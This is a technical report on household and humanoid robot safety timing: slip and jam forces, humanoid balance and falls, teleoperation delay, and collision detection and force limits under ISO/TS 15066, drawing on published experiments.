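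Each false alarm tightens the grip, so false alarms cause the same kind of damage as an unchecked reflex. Jian and colleagues found that simple detectors based on one signal reacted within one or two readings, but wrongly detected slip in about a fifth of all readings. Their own system reduced that share to below 1.6% and raised no false alarms in the 100 trials with the robot hand. A controller can also squeeze unnecessarily when a slip has ended, because the detector of Ayral and colleagues, for example, took 127 ms on average to recognise that the object had stopped. A designer might accept some unnecessary squeezing of a sturdy object such as a hammer, but not of a plastic cup.

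### When the hand keeps pushing

In a jam, the hand tries to keep moving and the object does not let it. A drawer catches on its runner, or a plug misses the socket and meets the wall. The force then grows with the distance that the hand pushes into the obstacle:

*added force = stiffness × speed × time*

Stiffness is the force needed to compress the hand and the obstacle together by a given distance. At 0.1 m/s, the hand advances 0.1 mm every millisecond. Against a stiffness of 100 N/mm, that adds 10 N per millisecond until something yields or a limit on the motors takes effect. The table shows how long the force takes to reach 50 N, a level picked purely for comparison:

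| Speed | Stiffness | Force added per ms | Time to 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 100 N/mm | 10 N | 5 ms |
| 0.01 m/s | 100 N/mm | 1 N | 50 ms |
| 0.1 m/s | 5 N/mm | 0.5 N | 100 ms |
| 0.01 m/s | 5 N/mm | 0.05 N | 1 s |

In the first case, even a reflex as fast as the 28 ms finger would be too late, because the force could have grown by 280 N. At that rate, the force would grow by 5,500 N in the 0.55 seconds before a remote command, but a household robot's motors would stall or the drawer would break long before it got that high.

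The protection therefore has to be in place before contact. A cap on motor torque limits how hard the robot can push, and it works without detecting anything, but it does not remove the arm's momentum. A hand and forearm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms, moving at 0.1 m/s, would produce a peak force of about 45 N against the same stiff surface even with the motors off. Slower movement and softer padding reduce that peak and also leave more time for a reflex, as the lower rows of the table show.

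Stopping is not always enough, because a hand that stops and holds its position keeps pressing. It has to back away or relax its joints. If somebody's fingers are blocking the drawer, the same limits on force against the human body apply as in close-range collisions. If a fork is blocking it, the robot can wait with the drawer half open, and a remote person has plenty of time to work out how to free it.

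### Spoiled tasks and injuries

Most slips only spoil a task. In the failed pours with the plastic cup, the cup gradually turned in the gripper until its mouth no longer pointed at the container, but the robot never dropped it. Spilling cold water this way makes a mess at worst.

If the cup held boiling water, the same slow rotation could scald someone. The time-to-harm would end when the water reached the rim, whether or not the cup fell. A knife is more like the pan. Dropped from 1 metre, it lands after 0.45 seconds at about 4.4 m/s, and whether it hits the floor or a foot is partly luck. A reflex has the same time to catch a knife as a wooden spoon of similar weight and friction, but missing the knife could do much more harm.

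This changes what counts as a good success rate. Suppose a robot carries a knife five times a day, the knife slips on one trip in 100, and the reflex catches 95% of slips. The robot would then drop a knife about once every 400 days. That rate would be excellent for spoons but probably unacceptable for knives in a home with small children. The laboratory rates also may not hold with wet handles and a moving robot.

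Dangerous objects therefore need safeguards that don't rely on catching them as they fall. The robot can refuse to pick them up, which is 1X's rule for NEO, or it can carry a knife in a closed box and hot drinks under a tight lid. A remote person can help decide what is safe to carry, as long as the robot asks before it lifts anything.

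## Falls of two-legged robots

A humanoid has to keep correcting its balance even when it is standing still, because its weight sits high above two small feet and once it leans slightly, gravity pulls it further over. A typical humanoid collapses when its motors lose power, while a robot on four wheels stays upright.

### The inverted pendulum

Engineers often simplify a standing humanoid to a linear inverted pendulum. All the mass sits at one point, the centre of mass, which moves at a constant height on top of a weightless leg. Pratt, Carff and colleagues (2006), in *Capture Point*, give its equation of motion:

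*acceleration = (g / h) × x*

Here *x* is the horizontal distance from the support point to the centre of mass, *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is 9.81 m/s². The further the pendulum leans, the more gravity accelerates it away from the support.

How fast a robot topples depends on the time constant, *T* = √(*h*/*g*). For a centre of mass at height *h* = 0.9 metres, *T* is 0.30 seconds. The robot's mass does not appear in the formula, so a heavy humanoid topples as fast as a light one of the same height. A shorter one topples faster, and *T* is 0.25 seconds for a centre of mass at 0.6 metres.

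The capture point is the point on the ground where the robot must place its support to come to rest without falling. For the pendulum, its distance from the current support point is:

*d = x + v × T*

where *v* is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass. If the robot is motionless, the capture point lies directly below the centre of mass. At 0.5 m/s it lies 15 cm further ahead.

If the support point stays fixed, the capture point moves at a speed of *v* + acceleration × *T*, which works out as *d*/*T*. Its speed is therefore proportional to its distance from the support, and the distance grows exponentially:

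*distance after time t = starting distance × e^(t/T)*

*Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016) uses the same equation, with time measured in units of *T*. The distance grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 0.30 seconds. The table shows what happens to an error of 2 cm during some of the delays from the earlier sections:

| Delay before any correction | Time | Error |
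|---|---|---|
| One cycle of an onboard controller running at 50 Hz | 0.02 s | 2.1 cm |
| Alert operator, perfect network | 0.25 s | 4.6 cm |
| Alert operator, best case with a real network | 0.55 s | 12 cm |
| Alert operator overseas | 0.75 s | 24 cm |

If the robot's foot extends 12 cm in front of the ankle, the capture point reaches the toes at about the moment the best-case remote command arrives. The pendulum model is inaccurate at large leans, but by then the robot is already in serious danger of falling.

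### Ankles, hips and steps

People and humanoids both shift pressure under their feet after a small push, bend or swing their upper body after a larger one, and take a step if neither is enough.

The ankle motors can move the centre of pressure, the point under the foot where the ground effectively pushes back. This point is the support in the pendulum model. The capture point always moves away from the support, so to drive it back the robot has to put the pressure beyond it. If the capture point is 2 cm in front of the ankle, pressure 4 cm in front moves it backwards as fast as pressure directly under the ankle would move it forwards. This works only while the capture point lies beneath the feet or between them.

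Beyond that area, the robot can bend sharply at the hips or swing its arms. Pratt and colleagues model this with a flywheel at the centre of mass. Spinning up the flywheel pushes the body the other way, but only briefly, because the robot has to brake the rotation before its joints reach their limits. This still widens the single capture point into a capture region, which gives the robot more choice about where to step.

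To stop in one step, the robot has to place its foot so that its support overlaps the capture region. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) notes that the robot cannot do this if the region lies entirely outside the swinging foot's reach. The robot then needs at least two steps to stop, and it may not be able to stop at all.

The capture point keeps moving while the foot is in the air, which leaves very little time to begin. Suppose a push sets a standing robot moving at 0.5 m/s, its foot takes 0.3 seconds to swing, and it can step up to 60 cm:

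- If the step starts immediately, the capture point is 41 cm away when the foot lands, which is within reach.
- If it starts 0.12 seconds later, the capture point is 60 cm away, at the limit.
- If it starts 0.55 seconds later, the capture point is 2.5 metres away.

After a push that sets the robot moving at 1 m/s, the capture point is 82 cm away even if the step starts immediately, so one step cannot prevent a fall.

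A slippery floor can also make the robot fall. According to Pratt and colleagues' equations, if the upper body doesn't help, the foot will slip unless the ratio *x*/*h* stays below the coefficient of friction. A centre of mass 30 cm to one side of the foot and 90 cm up needs a coefficient of at least 0.33. If a spill wets the tiles and lowers the coefficient to 0.2, a centre of mass at the same height can be at most 18 cm to the side.

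### The Beijing crash

In August 2026, a humanoid robot crashed during practice runs for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the robot was still running at top speed well past the finish line and hit a padded wall. It took several rapid steps backwards, then fell, and sparks flew from its hip.

Several videos show the crash from different angles, but they cannot show why the robot failed to brake. Landymore's outlet, Futurism, could not confirm that the footage was authentic. Reports differ on the details. Williams (2026), in *Humanoid robot loses control during the race*, places the crash at the World Robot Conference, while Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies the robot as a Unitree H1 and says it veered off course.

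The backward steps look like an attempt to regain balance. The wall threw the robot backwards, which put the capture point behind it. This is the spot where the robot would have had to step to come to a stop, and its feet apparently never reached it.

Anyone trying to prevent the crash would have had to act while the robot was still running, before it reached the wall. Its speed is uncertain, but *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Tien Kung robot ran 400 metres at the Games in 38.15 seconds, an average of 10.5 m/s. At that speed, a robot covers 5.8 metres in the 0.55 seconds before a remote command arrives. The pendulum formula would put its capture point more than 3 metres ahead. The formula does not accurately describe running, because both feet leave the ground, but a robot moving this fast clearly needs many steps to slow down.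 A sudden stop command could cause a fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) found that even a controller trained to stop a humanoid became unreliable at around 2 to 3 m/s.

Before the run began, a person could have set a lower speed or asked for a longer run-out area. Once the robot was stumbling backwards, only its own controller had a realistic chance of preventing a fall.

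### Keeping balance

An onboard balance controller uses the robot's tilt, rotation and joint angles to keep adjusting the motors. Some controllers calculate the capture point explicitly. Many newer ones are neural networks trained to balance in simulation, but the same physics limits how late they can respond.

Sun and colleagues report that during a public 400-metre race, the Tien Kung robot tripped over a rival lying on the track, adjusted its posture and kept running.

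*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) reports a more controlled test using Digit, a 1.6-metre, 48-kilogram robot from Agility Robotics. In simulation, its standing controller could withstand a sudden push in the back of up to 207 N, but a gradual push of only up to 29 N. The researchers added software that predicts falls and switches to Agility's own controller, which includes a fall-prevention strategy. The software detected the danger an average of 0.42 seconds after the start of a push, and switching prevented 97% of the falls that would otherwise have happened. They did not test how many falls Agility's controller would have prevented if it had run from the start, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the prediction.

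Delay can also cause falls. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified six causes in experiments with real robots: noisy sensors, pushes, slips, trips, delays, and differences between the real robot and the one its controller was trained on. To reproduce the delays in simulation, they added up to 200 ms between sensing and action. They combined up to three causes in each run, so the results do not show how much delay would cause a fall by itself. For comparison, a round trip across Waymo's US network takes 300 ms, not counting the time a person needs to react.

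### Recognising that a fall is unavoidable

At some point the robot should stop trying to stay up and start preparing to land. It needs to switch early enough to have time to move its limbs, but not so early that it throws itself to the ground after a stumble it could have recovered from.

Meng and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide whether a Unitree G1 humanoid is safe or falling. They simulated 81,920 disturbed walks and labelled the first two-thirds of each as safe and the last moments before impact as falling. They excluded the part in between from training because nobody could say exactly when the fall became unavoidable. The network takes less than 0.5 ms per decision and uses only sensors on the robot.

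When the "falling" label covered the last 0.2 seconds, the network gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable moments. When the label covered the last 0.4 seconds, the average warning increased to 0.70 seconds and the misclassification rate to 0.16%.

The network checks the robot 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so an error rate of 0.06% would mean 108 errors an hour. A single error could make the robot fall. Errors probably come in clusters, and ordinary walking should cause fewer of them than Meng and colleagues' disturbed walks. The network also raised no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed a real robot. Still, a household robot would need a much longer test.

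*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots doing flips. Its system predicts whether the robot will fall within roughly the next second under its current controller. If so, the system checks whether a second controller could abandon the flip and land the robot on its feet. If that wouldn't work either, the robot makes a protective fall. In 13 side flips by a real LimX Oli humanoid, the system correctly recognised all eight successes and all five failures.

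The warning times are hard to compare because the motions and the definition of a fall differ:

| Experiment | Motion | Average warning | Warning ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Disturbed walking, simulated | 0.41 s | The robot hits the ground |
| Ju and colleagues | Front flips, simulated | 0.42 s | Anything but a foot touches the ground |
| Ju and colleagues | Side flips, real robot | 0.54 s | The matching simulation ends in a fall |
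| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Standing and pushed, simulated | 1.17 s | The centre of mass is below 10% of its starting height |

In the two shortest cases, the robot would on average hit the ground before a remote command arrived, even in the best case. In the real side flips, the command would arrive at about the same time as the robot hit the ground, leaving no time to carry it out.

Digit's 1.17 seconds look more promising for a remote operator, and some falls are slower still. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023), an earlier study of Digit, includes a simulated push of 224 N, only slightly more than the 207 N the controller could withstand, with 2.95 seconds of warning. The fall probably took so long because, under the pendulum equation, a small initial error needs more time to grow.

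An operator could sometimes press a button within these times, but a robot that has already detected the problem can respond without waiting for a person, as with a slip. These times are averages, so some falls give much less warning.

### Falling with less damage

A protective fall spreads the impact over sturdy parts of the body and over a longer time. Meng and colleagues trained a controller to do this by penalising large forces and weighting contact with the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as contact with the shins or shoulders. The robot learned to pull in its legs to lower its pelvis, brace with its elbows and turn its hands away from the floor.

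In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 N, compared with 4,036 N when the walking controller kept running. This is the 68% reduction given in the paper's summary. Compared with damping mode, in which the joints only resist movement, the reduction was 59%. On a real G1, the peak impulse (force accumulated over time) was 22% lower than in damping mode. This reduction is smaller, but it does not directly contradict the simulation because impulse and force are different measurements.

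The robot in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned similar movements, forming a triangle with its arms and spreading its legs. Soft padding can also help, and it does not need a prediction or a working motor. The tests in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) included cutting the power to a dancing robot. The same researchers also trained a robot to turn so that its padded parts hit the ground first.

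Ju and colleagues' results show why it is worth trying to land upright. They tested several versions of their system on simulated front flips with random disturbances:

| System | Flips ending in a fall | Flips with head contact |
|---|---|---|
| Flip controller only | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Always tries to land on its feet | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Always falls protectively | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Chooses, and can change its mind | 26.1% | 1.6% |

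The full system protects the robot's head best, but someone standing next to the robot might prefer the version that always tries to land on its feet, because it falls less than a third as often. On the real Oli, this landing controller worked in 17 of 19 trials and the protective fall worked in 12 of 16.

None of these experiments measured whether protective falls prevent injuries to people. A robot that spreads its legs or throws out its arms may hit someone it would otherwise have missed. At the Games, a weightlifting humanoid toppled into the judges' table, according to Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026). If a robot of Digit's height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6.9 m/s, faster than an object dropped from the same height. Folding the legs reduces this speed, but choosing a safe direction to fall also requires knowing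 where people are.

Meng and colleagues' controller has no camera input and works reliably only on nearly flat ground. A controller needs vision to handle stairs and ledges, where the worst falls happen. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes a controller that uses vision to soften falls and stand up again on varied terrain. For now, keeping people at a distance probably protects them better than relying on the robot to avoid hitting them when it falls.

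### Steering a robot without balancing it

A person can remotely control a walking humanoid because the operator does not have to do all the balancing. *Bilateral humanoid teleoperation system using whole-body exoskeleton cockpit TABLIS* (Ishiguro, Makabe and colleagues, 2020) describes a seat with motorised arms and legs that lets a person move a full-size humanoid called JAXON. The operator guides the robot's steps and feels the height of the floor with their legs, but software on the robot's side changes commands that would make it fall.

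The software keeps the capture point inside the area that both feet would cover if the raised foot came down. If the balance measurements fall outside the area under the standing foot, the software lowers the raised foot, even if the operator still has a foot raised. It ignores the operator's centre of mass because a seated person cannot usefully shift their weight for the robot.

Other researchers have let operators do more of the balancing, using a device that pushes on the operator's waist to convey the robot's motion. Ishiguro and colleagues write that passing the operator's movements to the robot with little correction allows faster and more dynamic motion but makes the robot less stable.

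The pendulum equation gives a rough limit on the delay at which this could work. An operator who corrects the robot in proportion to its lean and its speed can stabilise the pendulum only if the total delay is less than √2 × *T*, whatever strength of correction they choose. For a centre of mass at 0.9 metres, that is 0.43 seconds. With a perfect network, an alert operator's delay of 0.25 seconds would be within the limit, but the best case with a real network is 0.55 seconds, which exceeds it. Someone who could predict the robot's motion perfectly might do better, but they could not predict outside disturbances such as a push from a dog.

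A remote person can still make a fall less likely by choosing the robot's route and pace. Slowing from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s cuts the distance between the centre of mass and the capture point from 30 cm to 15 cm. The person can also send the robot around a wet patch, keep it off the stairs or make it wait until a toddler has left the room. These instructions can take several seconds to arrive, as long as the robot waits for them before entering the risky area.

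## Collisions at close range

A robot with a firm grip and good balance can still hit someone. Its arm may swing just as a person steps forward, or a child may reach into a drawer that the robot is closing. Engineers can make the robot stop before contact or make the contact too weak to do harm. The robot may have a second or more to stop for someone walking across a kitchen, but once it touches a hand, the force can peak within a few milliseconds.

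### Stopping before contact

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people, includes a method called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot has to stop if that distance falls below a minimum, the protective separation distance. If both speeds stay constant until the robot brakes, the minimum is:

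*separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + intrusion distance + sensor error + robot position error*

- The person's speed counts for the whole period, because the person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. If nothing measures this speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s straight towards the robot.
- The reaction time ends when the robot starts to brake. Until then, the robot keeps moving at full speed.
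- The stopping time and braking distance cover the braking itself. Reaction time and stopping time together make up the response time.
- The intrusion distance is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before the sensor registers it.
- The last two terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds and travels 0.15 metres while braking. The last three terms add 0.2 metres in total. The table compares an onboard function that reacts in 0.1 seconds with two remote operators, one who reacts in the best-case time of 0.55 seconds and one who takes 5 seconds. The 5-second time lies between the Newcastle remote driver's first reaction times when watching the screens and when reading.

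| Reaction time | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Braking and allowances | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.35 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.55 s | 1.36 m | 0.55 m | 0.35 m | 2.3 m |
| 5 s | 8.48 m | 5.00 m | 0.35 m | 13.8 m |

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the gap needed between the person and the robot, because the gap closes at their combined speed. Raising the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.55 seconds adds 1.2 metres, and raising it from 0.1 to 5 seconds adds 12.7 metres.

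In a kitchen 4 metres long, the onboard function would let the robot work at one end while somebody cooks at the other. The alert operator would have to stop it whenever anyone came within 2.3 metres, which is more than half the room's length. The slower operator would have to send the stop command while the person was still 13.8 metres away, probably in another room and out of the camera's view.

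Slowing the robot helps the onboard function much more than it helps the operators. At 0.25 m/s, with equally hard braking, the three distances become 0.5, 1.3 and 9.6 metres. The robot now adds very little to the closing speed, but the person still walks just as fast.

The method also suits functions that run outside the robot, such as tracking everyone in the room with ceiling cameras. The building's network delay then counts toward the reaction time, and each additional 100 ms adds 26 cm to the required separation.

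Some of these numbers rest on assumptions that favor the robot. A running child and a hand grabbing a falling cup both move faster than 1.6 m/s. A scanner at ankle height needs a much larger intrusion distance, because a person can lean over the beam long before a foot breaks it.

A household robot sometimes has to come within arm's reach of a person, to hand them a cup or help them out of a chair. At that range there is no separation distance left to monitor, so safety depends on how hard the robot can hit or squeeze.

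### Blows and squeezes

ISO/TS 15066 allows contact between a robot and a person if the force and pressure stay below certain limits. It distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that can recoil, such as a hand held out in mid-air. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part so that it cannot get away, for example by pinning a hand against a worktop.

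*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the force limits for the back of the non-dominant hand as 280 N during the first 0.5 seconds of contact and 140 N after that. A brief blow therefore only has to meet the higher limit, but the force of a squeeze must fall to the lower limit within half a second.

Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) write in *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* that the hand is the most sensitive body part in the specification apart from the head. A robot speed that is acceptable near people's hands may therefore be too fast near their faces.

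The limits are based on the onset of pain. For the human arm, Rustler and colleagues give pain thresholds of 100 to 300 N per square centimetre. A force of 280 N exceeds the highest of these if it acts on less than about 0.9 cm², so the rim of a pan can hurt at a force that a flat, padded palm could apply safely. Researchers dispute the limits, and some tests suggest they are too strict. However, the limits were written for adults at work, and a household robot may also bump into a toddler or a frail 90-year-old.

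### The first few milliseconds

The specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the moving part of the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring represents the flesh and bone that the robot compresses. The two masses combine into a single reduced mass:

*reduced mass = robot mass × body mass / (robot mass + body mass)*

At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the energy of the collision. This gives the peak force:

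*peak force = speed × √(stiffness × reduced mass)*

The force rises along a quarter of a sine wave, so the time to the peak is:

*time to peak = (π/2) × √(reduced mass / stiffness)*

The specification uses a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 0.6 kilograms for the hand. It lets designers estimate a robot arm's effective mass as the mass of its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. Svarny and colleagues put the moving mass of the KUKA LBR iiwa, a robot arm built to work near people, at about 20 kilograms, so its effective mass is about 10 kilograms when its gripper is empty.

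The reduced mass is then 0.57 kilograms, and the force peaks after 4.3 ms. The result depends on how much of the body moves with the hand. Rustler and colleagues use 5.6 kilograms for a whole arm, and a pinned hand behaves as if it were infinitely heavy:

| What the robot hits | Time to peak | Peak force at 0.5 m/s | Speed at which the peak reaches 280 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that moves freely | 4.3 ms | 103 N | 1.36 m/s |
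| Hand with the whole arm behind it | 11 ms | 259 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Pinned hand | 18 ms | 433 N | 0.32 m/s |

The time from contact to peak force does not depend on the robot's speed. A slower robot hits less hard, but it has no more time to react before the force peaks.

If the robot cannot sense the person before it touches them, contact is the first detectable sign of failure. Time-to-harm is then at most a few milliseconds for a free hand. A remote command takes 0.55 seconds to arrive, more than 120 times as long as the force of such a blow takes to peak. Even an onboard controller that checks its sensors 1,000 times a second would get only four readings before the peak, and the motors would still have to respond.

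The model is fairly crude. Rustler and colleagues write that half the moving mass is usually more than the effective mass, which varies with the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. In some of Svarny and colleagues' tests, the robot stayed within the force limits at up to four times the speed that the specification's formula allows. But when they worked backwards from the measured impulse, they got a mass of about 60 kilograms in some collisions, for a robot whose calculated effective mass was 12.5 kilograms. They suspect the controller's behaviour during the impact explains the difference, and recommend measuring the forces on the actual robot where it will work.

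### Sensing contact through the motors

A robot can detect a collision with a touch-sensitive skin or infer one from its motors. The usual way to infer one is with a momentum observer, which calculates how the arm's momentum should change given the torque from the motors and the pull of gravity. If the momentum changes in some other way, something outside the robot is probably pushing on it.

Galbally and Jorda (2018), in *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators*, derive the equation. For an arm that starts at rest, it is:

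*r = K × [p − ∫ (τ + c − g + r) dt]*

- *r* is the residual, the observer's estimate of the torque that the contact puts on each joint.
- *p* is the momentum, calculated from the joint speeds and the masses of the arm's parts.
- *τ* is the motor torque and *g* is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity.
- *c* corrects for the way moving joints affect one another.
- *K* is the gain, which sets how fast the estimate reacts.

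The integral adds up the momentum that the arm should have gained. If nothing touches the arm, the calculated and actual momentum agree and *r* stays near zero. During a contact, *r* moves towards the true contact torque:

*rate of change of r = K × (contact torque − r)*

The observer doesn't need acceleration measurements, which are usually noisy. It also shows roughly where the contact occurred, because a collision affects only the joints between the robot's base and the point of contact. In Galbally and Jorda's simulations of a four-joint arm, the estimated force was within 0.5 N of the true force, except briefly at the moment of impact, when the estimate lagged behind.

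That lag comes from the gain, *K*. Engineers at Leibniz University Hannover set it so that the estimate covers 63% of a sudden change in 50 ms. In one set of tests, they counted an estimated force above 10 N as a contact. The estimate would cross that threshold 2.6 ms after the force jumped instantly to 200 N, but 35 ms after a jump to 20 N. Hard blows are therefore quicker to detect than gentle ones, though real forces build up gradually and take longer to detect than these figures.

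A higher gain or a lower threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. In those tests, the estimate was already wrong by up to 5 N when the robot was moving freely.

### How fast robots detect a collision

The Hannover robot is a parallel robot, in which several chains of links hold up a single platform. The motors sit on the fixed base, so the moving parts are light. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, Mohammad, Schappler and Ortmaier (2023) drove it into a soft traffic cone at 0.4 to 0.9 m/s and compared three versions of the observer. After detecting a contact, the robot stopped driving its motors towards the target.

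Detecting the contacts took 9 to 58 ms. Detection took about 10 ms for collisions with the platform and 20 to 27 ms for collisions with the links. It was slowest when the cone got trapped between two links. The standard momentum observer needed 58 ms to detect this, and a variant that converges faster needed 33 ms.

Kim, Llado and Sentis (2015), in *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms*, tested a three-wheeled base that can roll in any direction. Torque sensors between its motors and wheels detected collisions anywhere on its body, including the wheels. The researchers drove it at 0.22 m/s into a stationary 13.6-kilogram dummy on a slide. A magnet held a sprung bumper in place between them until the impact. The base took 105 ms to detect the collision, and could have travelled another 2.3 cm in that time.

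They also slid the dummy into the stationary base at 0.5 m/s, using three bumpers:

| Bumper | Time to detection |
|---|---|
| Hard plastic | 45 ms |
| Foam, spring and magnet | 85 ms |
| Foam and spring | 95 ms |

The two softer bumpers reduced the peak torque on the wheel by about 20% but roughly doubled the detection time. A soft surface spreads the force over a longer period, so the force takes longer to reach the threshold. The magnet recovered a little of the lost time because it held the bumper rigid at first.

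The fastest of these detections took 9 ms, but the force on a free hand can peak in 4.3 ms. The comparison is indirect because the cone and the dummy were softer or heavier than a hand. Detection may also be slower on many humanoids. Unlike the Hannover robot, most humanoids have geared joints, and friction in the gears makes it harder to infer an outside force from the motor current.

### What has to be limited in advance

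If the first peak can pass before the robot detects anything, its size depends on conditions that designers set before the contact.

Speed has the most direct effect, because in the model halving it halves the peak force. The specification's formula limits the KUKA arm to 0.32 m/s for striking a pinned hand, or 0.16 m/s if the force must never exceed the 140 N clamping limit.

The effect of a robot's mass depends on what the robot hits. Doubling the effective mass from 10 to 20 kilograms raises the force on a freely moving hand by only about 1.5%, because the light hand is knocked away, but raises the force on a pinned hand by 41%. A lighter robot therefore helps mainly in clamping and in collisions with heavier parts of the body.

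An object in the robot's hand adds to the moving mass. If a robot forearm and hand with an effective mass of 2 kilograms pick up the 4.5-kilogram pan of water, the force on a person's pinned hand is 80% higher at the same speed. The pan's hard rim also reaches the person before any padding on the robot does.

A walking humanoid can hit a person with the mass of its whole body. If all 30 kilograms of NEO moved together into a hand pinned against a worktop, the force would reach 280 N at only 0.19 m/s, according to the model. Padding would raise the speed needed to reach that force, but the estimate suggests that a robot should walk very slowly when people are working next to it.

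Padding reduces the peak force by absorbing part of the energy and spreading the impact over a longer time. Svarny and colleagues tested a commercial air-filled skin with pads that compress by up to 16 mm. In the spring model, a pad stiffness of 3 N/mm delays the peak force on a free hand from 4.3 ms to 22 ms after contact and, at 1 m/s, lowers it from 206 N to about 40 N.

The measured benefits were smaller, partly because the researchers used a heavier target. They ran 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a force sensor that imitates the back of a hand. For transient contacts, the sensor sat on a 5.3-kilogram mass that could slide back on impact. The pads lowered the peak force by 40% to 46%.

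The skin can also sense a contact through the rise in its air pressure, and then stop the robot. This allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the soft material from the effect of the stop. The table shows how far the peak force fell compared with the same robot without a pad:

| Robot and contact | Pad only | Pad that also stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| UR10e, transient | 40% | 39% |
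| KUKA iiwa, transient | 46% | 45% |
| UR10e, clamping | 6% | 56% |
| KUKA iiwa, clamping | 26% | 67% |

Stopping the robot made a large difference to the peak in clamping contacts but none in transient contacts. The robot's skin reacted to a force of only about 2 N, so the robot could start braking while the pad was still compressing. At 0.3 m/s, compressing the pad by 16 mm takes 53 ms, which is long enough for a fast stop to take effect before the robot's hard surface presses on the hand.

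The last column depends heavily on the settings. The clamping figures are for each robot's strictest stop. When the skin triggered a gentler stop on the UR10e, the reduction was only 10%. The KUKA also has its own torque sensors, which can stop it. When the researchers set these to trigger the strictest stop too, the reduction was 32% with the pad alone and 40% with the sensing skin, so the skin contributed less.

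A touch-sensitive skin avoids much of the trade-off that Kim and colleagues found with their bumpers. Its padding can be soft without delaying detection because the sensor is inside the padding rather than between the motors and the wheels.

The drawback of a very sensitive skin is that it stops the robot at every light touch. Rustler and colleagues adjusted the sensitivity of 11 pads on a UR10e arm 25 times a second, according to how hard each part of the arm could hit someone at that moment. It took a firmer touch on slow or light parts to stop the robot. In a pick-and-place task with deliberate collisions, the average time fell from 10.0 to 7.3 seconds, including a penalty for each stop. But their setup read the skin only once every 33 ms, so it could easily miss the start of a blow to a free hand.

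### Releasing a trapped hand

After the first peak, a transient contact usually ends within a fraction of a second, whether or not the robot detects it, but a clamping contact can last until the robot moves away. Fast detection is useful during clamping even if it comes too late to reduce the peak, because it can end the squeeze before the stricter 140 N limit applies.

A robot may keep a person clamped after it stops. In Svarny and colleagues' tests, the UR10e usually bounced back after a clamping contact, but its emergency stop locked the arm in place. Locking the arm reduced the first peak in force but left a lasting force below 140 N. The KUKA iiwa stayed in place after contact, and its force exceeded 140 N in some tests, even with a pad. A third robot, a 255-kilogram industrial arm, kept pressing on the sensor after stopping.

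*SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) describes a parallel robot that researchers in Hannover programmed to move away from whatever it hits. A momentum observer detects the contact, and a neural network classifies it as a collision or a clamping. The robot retreats after a collision; after a clamping, it opens the gap between the links that are squeezing the object.

The tests covered 72 contacts with a plastic pylon fixed in place, at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. The robot detected and ended each contact in 25 to 275 ms. These times run from first touch to release, so they are not comparable with the 9 to 58 ms in the earlier study, which covered only detection. Collisions ended within 125 ms, but clamping took longer. All forces stayed below the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

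The robot also ended collisions sooner at higher speeds, because the force rose faster and crossed the detection threshold earlier. But after detecting a clamping contact, the robot took longer to open the gap when the contact was harder, possibly because the pylon had gone further in.

In one clamping test, the force fell almost to zero after about 100 ms but then rose again, and the contact lasted around 300 ms in total. The researchers write that a person might not manage to pull free during such a brief drop in force.

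Retreating also creates new risks. The neural network correctly identified 80% of clamping cases and 85% of collisions, and after a misclassification the robot could move in a direction that tightens the clamp. If the estimated force passes a second, higher threshold, the robot therefore stops retreating and lets its joints go slack. It must also avoid hitting itself. In a simulation without this precaution, one retreat led to a self-collision after 220 ms.

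Kim and colleagues had a similar problem with their wheeled base, which tipped over if it accelerated too hard away from a collision. They tuned its reaction to keep the acceleration just below the level that would tip it, but the front wheel still lifted off the floor in one test.

The SafePR tests do not show what would happen to a person's hand. A pylon has a different mass and stiffness than a hand, and the tests covered only straight-on contacts with one object at a time. The forces were low partly because the robot's moving parts are light, so a heavier robot with the same software would probably hit harder.

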